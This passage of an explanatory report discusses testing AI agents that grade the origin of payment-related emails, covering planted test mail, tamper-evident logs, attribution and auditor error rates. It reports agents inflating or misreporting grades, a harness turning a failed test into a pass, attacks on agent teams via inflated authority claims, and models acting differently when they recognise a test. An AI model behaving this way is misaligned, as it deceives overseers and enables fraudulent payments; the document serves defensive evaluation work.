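Ordinary mail often leaves the true sender in doubt. Testers can avoid this by writing some of the messages themselves and sending them through the working system:

1. They register each message's true origin and the correct grade at each stage before sending it.
2. They send it from outside, so that it passes through the real mail server and the real agents.
3. They set the payment software to block any payment that results, without telling the agents.
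4. They compare every agent's grade with the register.
5. They remove the message and anything the agents wrote from it, including notes in the supplier database.

Smyth and colleagues kept a similar register of the defects they planted in the files. Before the main test, they confirmed that a model given only the relevant files reported each defect, and that it stopped once they removed the defect. In the main test, agents reported a defect 83.2 per cent of the time when they had read all the evidence for it and 1.8 per cent when they hadn't. Anyone testing provenance claims could likewise record whether the inbox agent opened the mail server's results, to tell an agent that never looked from one that looked and misreported.

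A paired test goes further by varying only the origin. The inbox agent receives the same email about the new bank account in two separate runs, once with the supplier's valid signature and once without, and its grade should change. In a second pair, only the tone changes, and the grade should stay the same. An agent that passes only the first pair may respond correctly to signatures but also trust confident prose.

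In *Agent-Canary-Mas*, Liu, Gai and colleagues (2026) built 975 pairs of this kind to study attacks on teams of agents. Both versions of a task have the same goal, starting data, roles and tools, but in one, a participant misuses something it controls, such as its description of its own abilities. The researchers recorded separately whether the misuse succeeded at first and whether it changed the outcome of the task.

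The two results often differed. Under one protocol, content that claimed too much authority got through in 89 to 97 per cent of tests, depending on the model, but changed the outcome in at most 19 per cent of those tests. A false delivery route got through in only 57 to 67 per cent of tests, but changed the outcome in at least 93 per cent of those. Testers who measured only the inbox agent's inflation could therefore misjudge which errors lead to wrong payments.

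### How much a clean result proves

If an agent inflates a share f of its grades, the chance that n independent tests find no inflation is

(1 − f)ⁿ

If the true rate is 1 per cent, the chance of getting 300 clean trials in a row is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 per cent. A clean result in 300 trials is therefore compatible with a true rate of up to about 1 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. After n clean trials the upper limit is roughly 3/n, so lowering it to 0.1 per cent takes about 3,000 clean trials.

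The trials also have to be independent. If testers make 300 messages by changing the names in ten templates, the agent may treat all the versions of a template alike, and the 300 messages could provide little more evidence than ten trials. The limit applies only to mail that resembles the test mail, and a fraudster will look for messages that differ from it.

Random samples are especially weak for testing rare but important messages. If 1 email in 200 concerns a change of bank details, a random sample of 300 contains only 1.5 of them on average, and there is a 22 per cent chance that it contains none. The company should test such emails separately by creating several hundred that cover missing check results, lookalike domains and wrong grades from earlier relays. It can then estimate the error rate for all mail by weighting the error rate for each type of email by how common that type is.

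### Records the agent can't edit

These comparisons are only as reliable as the log. Nian and colleagues rank log protection in four levels: none, append-only, hash-linked, and signed. The highest level need not be slow. One system they cite checks each tool call before it runs and writes a signed, hash-linked record, with a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds.

But this protection only shows that nobody changed the record after it was written. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when the record is false from the start. The harness, the software that runs an agent's tools, usually writes the record too. They made one harness omit the model's reply from its record in 14 runs and invent a sentence in 14 others. The harness's own hash chain verified all 28 records.

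Harnesses can also leave things out of their records by accident. SWE-agent, a widely used coding harness, rejected some replies in which the model made several tool calls at once, and recorded neither the reply nor the rejection. This happened in 19 of its 28 runs with GPT-5.5. None of the 16 agent frameworks that Dai and colleagues examined keeps a record that an outsider can check without trusting the framework.

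The proposed solution is a separate process that logs everything that passes between the harness and the model, every program the harness starts, and every file it changes. Software then compares this log with the harness's own record to find what the harness omitted or invented. With all the rules fixed in advance, this comparison found 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered records.

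The second writer needs to watch both the model and the tools. In one experiment, the harness changed a failed test result to a pass before the model saw it, so the log of the model's messages contained the same falsehood. In all 11 cases, only the test program's own exit code revealed the change. If faulty software wrongly showed the inbox agent that a signature had verified, the agent would honestly report a false grade, and the company would need the mail server's own record to discover the error.

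These tests covered five coding harnesses, with tasks of at most seven minutes. The method also depends on the second writer's operator being honest, although the model provider's copies can provide a further check. All 708 copies the researchers retrieved matched their log exactly.

### Reconstructing who said what

After a wrong payment, investigators have to find the agent that introduced the error. Liu and colleagues gave a model two sets of records of the same harmful runs and asked it to name the agent responsible. With only the logs that the communication protocols normally keep, the model's average F1 score was 29.7 per cent. It rose to 95.5 per cent when the records also linked the agent the system had selected to what that agent delivered, who used that output and what happened as a result.

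| Protocol | F1 with ordinary logs | F1 with linked records |
|---|---|---|
| Agent2Agent | 20.0% | 100.0% |
| Agent Network Protocol | 0.0% | 93.9% |
| Bot Coordination Service | 69.0% | 92.6% |

The ordinary logs contained many events but often didn't connect them. For the bank-account message, the record has to show both that the digest reached the payments agent and that the agent chose the account number using that line in the digest, not the supplier's contract. The attackers in this study couldn't tamper with the records, so the high scores show the value of complete records, but the study didn't test how well investigators would cope with forged ones.

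If all the logs are missing, the text may hold some evidence. In *When Only the Final Text Survives*, Nian, Cao and colleagues (2026) give each agent a secret key that slightly alters its choice of words. An auditor with all the keys can estimate which agent wrote each passage. With four to six agents, this method attributed 82 to 87 per cent of tokens correctly. Two language models given only the text attributed at most 32 per cent correctly.

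Finding the agent that caused a failure was much harder. With the agents' names removed from transcripts, a model identified the responsible agent in 21 to 24 per cent of cases using the method, and in at most 4 per cent without it. The method requires every agent to cooperate, and heavy rewriting weakens the signal. The method would probably show that the summarising agent wrote the digest line, which nobody disputes, but not recover the inbox agent's sentence that the line was based on.

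Wang and colleagues catalogued 25 benchmark entries and found none that follows provenance from the original evidence through tools, memory and messages to the final action and any repair. Document-retrieval benchmarks label the evidence but not the tool calls, while security benchmarks include the tool calls but don't label the evidence behind each claim. Wang and colleagues argue that researchers need to publish labelled links and replayable runs, because more tasks of the current kind won't fill the gap. Their survey isn't exhaustive, since they found its works by following citations from 15 starting points.

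Replaying a run can show whether one item influenced another. An investigator could delete the note in the supplier database, run the payments agent again and see whether it still chooses the new account. But people may reasonably disagree about which links belong in a complete account, for example when the agent had two sufficient reasons to pay. Wang and colleagues therefore recommend scoring logged links separately from links that people judged, and reporting how often the judges agreed.

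### Agents that recognise a test

An agent might grade carefully only when it detects signs of a test. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that a simple classifier could distinguish test prompts from ordinary ones using the internal states of any of the six models studied. This doesn't establish that the models act on the difference.

The evidence is mixed on whether models behave differently when they think they are being tested. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites one study in which adding or removing thoughts about being tested changed how often models took covert actions, and another that found at most small effects on the answers of open models. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites research in which recognising a test, acting on that recognition and controlling it varied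 independently. It also reports that an outside evaluator once declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model seemed to recognise the evaluation.

*EvalDetectBench* (2026) points out that a model may behave better than usual because it is being tested, or worse because it realises that nothing in a simulation has real consequences. Searching the model's reasoning for remarks about tests isn't enough to detect this, since the model may recognise a test without mentioning it.

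For grades that depend on a logged check, the company can compare all live messages with the log, so there is no separate test for the agent to recognise. For other grades, testers can hide messages of known origin in ordinary mail and compare the results with a human review of real messages. If the agent inflates 1 per cent of grades in the tests and 5 per cent in similar live mail, it may be recognising the tests, although the live messages may also be harder to grade.

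### Auditors that make the same mistakes

Many companies will use a language model to judge whether a paraphrase kept its meaning or whether two sources are independent. Like Arslan's auditor, such a model may repeat the errors of the agents it checks. It may also overrate its own evidence. Dai and colleagues used three models as auditors, and each overstated, by 18 to 55 percentage points, the share of its citations that rested on something other than the agent's own words.

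The same auditors often missed changes to the records. One of them flagged 49 per cent of the altered records and 5 per cent of the unaltered ones. If 100 records in 1,000 were altered, this auditor would flag 49 of them and 45 of the other 900. The total of 94 is close to the number of altered records, but nearly half the flags would be wrong and 51 alterations would go unnoticed.

A company that knows these two rates can at least correct its estimate:

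true rate = (flagged rate − false-alarm rate) / (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

Here that gives (0.094 − 0.05) / (0.49 − 0.05) = 10 per cent. To learn the rates, the company has to test the auditor on cases with known answers, including honest ones. The correction doesn't show which messages are affected.

Using auditors from several developers helps less than their agreement may suggest. Li and colleagues hid the names of the models that wrote the emails, so that a judge couldn't favour its own developer's models, and repeated the classification with judges from two other developers. The new judges agreed with the first on 93 to 94 per cent of emails, but in a small sample all three found fewer problems than a human reviewer did. Most disagreements about the problem emails arose because one judge missed a claim that needed checking. When two judges picked out comparable claims, the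 software that checked those claims against the simulation's log almost never gave conflicting verdicts. People should therefore review some of the messages that the auditor passed, as well as those it flagged.

### Who keeps the records and withdraws high grades

An agent's operator shouldn't hold the only record of the agent's grades. The payments company can keep every message and record it receives, while the other firm keeps its own logs and regularly sends a hash of them to an outside party. The hashes expose later changes to the logs without revealing the contents of anyone's email to the outside party. Wang and colleagues suggest committing only to a record's structure, also to protect privacy, but note that withholding private details can remove what an auditor needs to check.

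An outside investigator should handle disputes between firms, because each side has a reason to blame the other's agent. Contracts can require both firms to answer the investigator within a fixed time, much as telephone companies must answer traceback requests. The investigator can then compare the firms' logs and run the disputed check again where possible. If the logs don't settle the dispute, the investigator should rule it "undecidable" and order that the missing field be recorded in future.

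Someone also needs the power to stop an agent from giving high grades. Within a company, this should be a risk or audit team, not the team whose results depend on fast payments. Between companies, each recipient can decide which agents' A grades to accept, but a shared body would see errors that no single recipient could. That body should test the agents itself instead of relying on their operators' descriptions, unlike the telephone industry's board, which accepts database entries that nobody has checked.

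A single wrong A is a poor reason for withdrawal. An agent that gives 10,000 As with an error rate of 0.1 per cent will make about ten mistakes, while a careless agent that gives only 20 may make none. The body should therefore set a maximum error rate and require enough test results to show that the agent is probably below it. Reporting a check that never took place is more serious and should lead to immediate suspension while the investigator looks for the cause. Suspension also makes the penalty for inflating a grade much larger than the value of having one message accepted, which matters when audits are rare.

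Recipients can enforce a suspension in software by treating the agent's As as "not checked". Its messages still get through, and honest suppliers only have to wait for a call. The company should also look up earlier payments that relied on those As and check the accounts again. To regain the right to give As, the agent should pass new tests on the kind of message it got wrong. The tests should include enough honest cases to show whether it has stopped giving As altogether.
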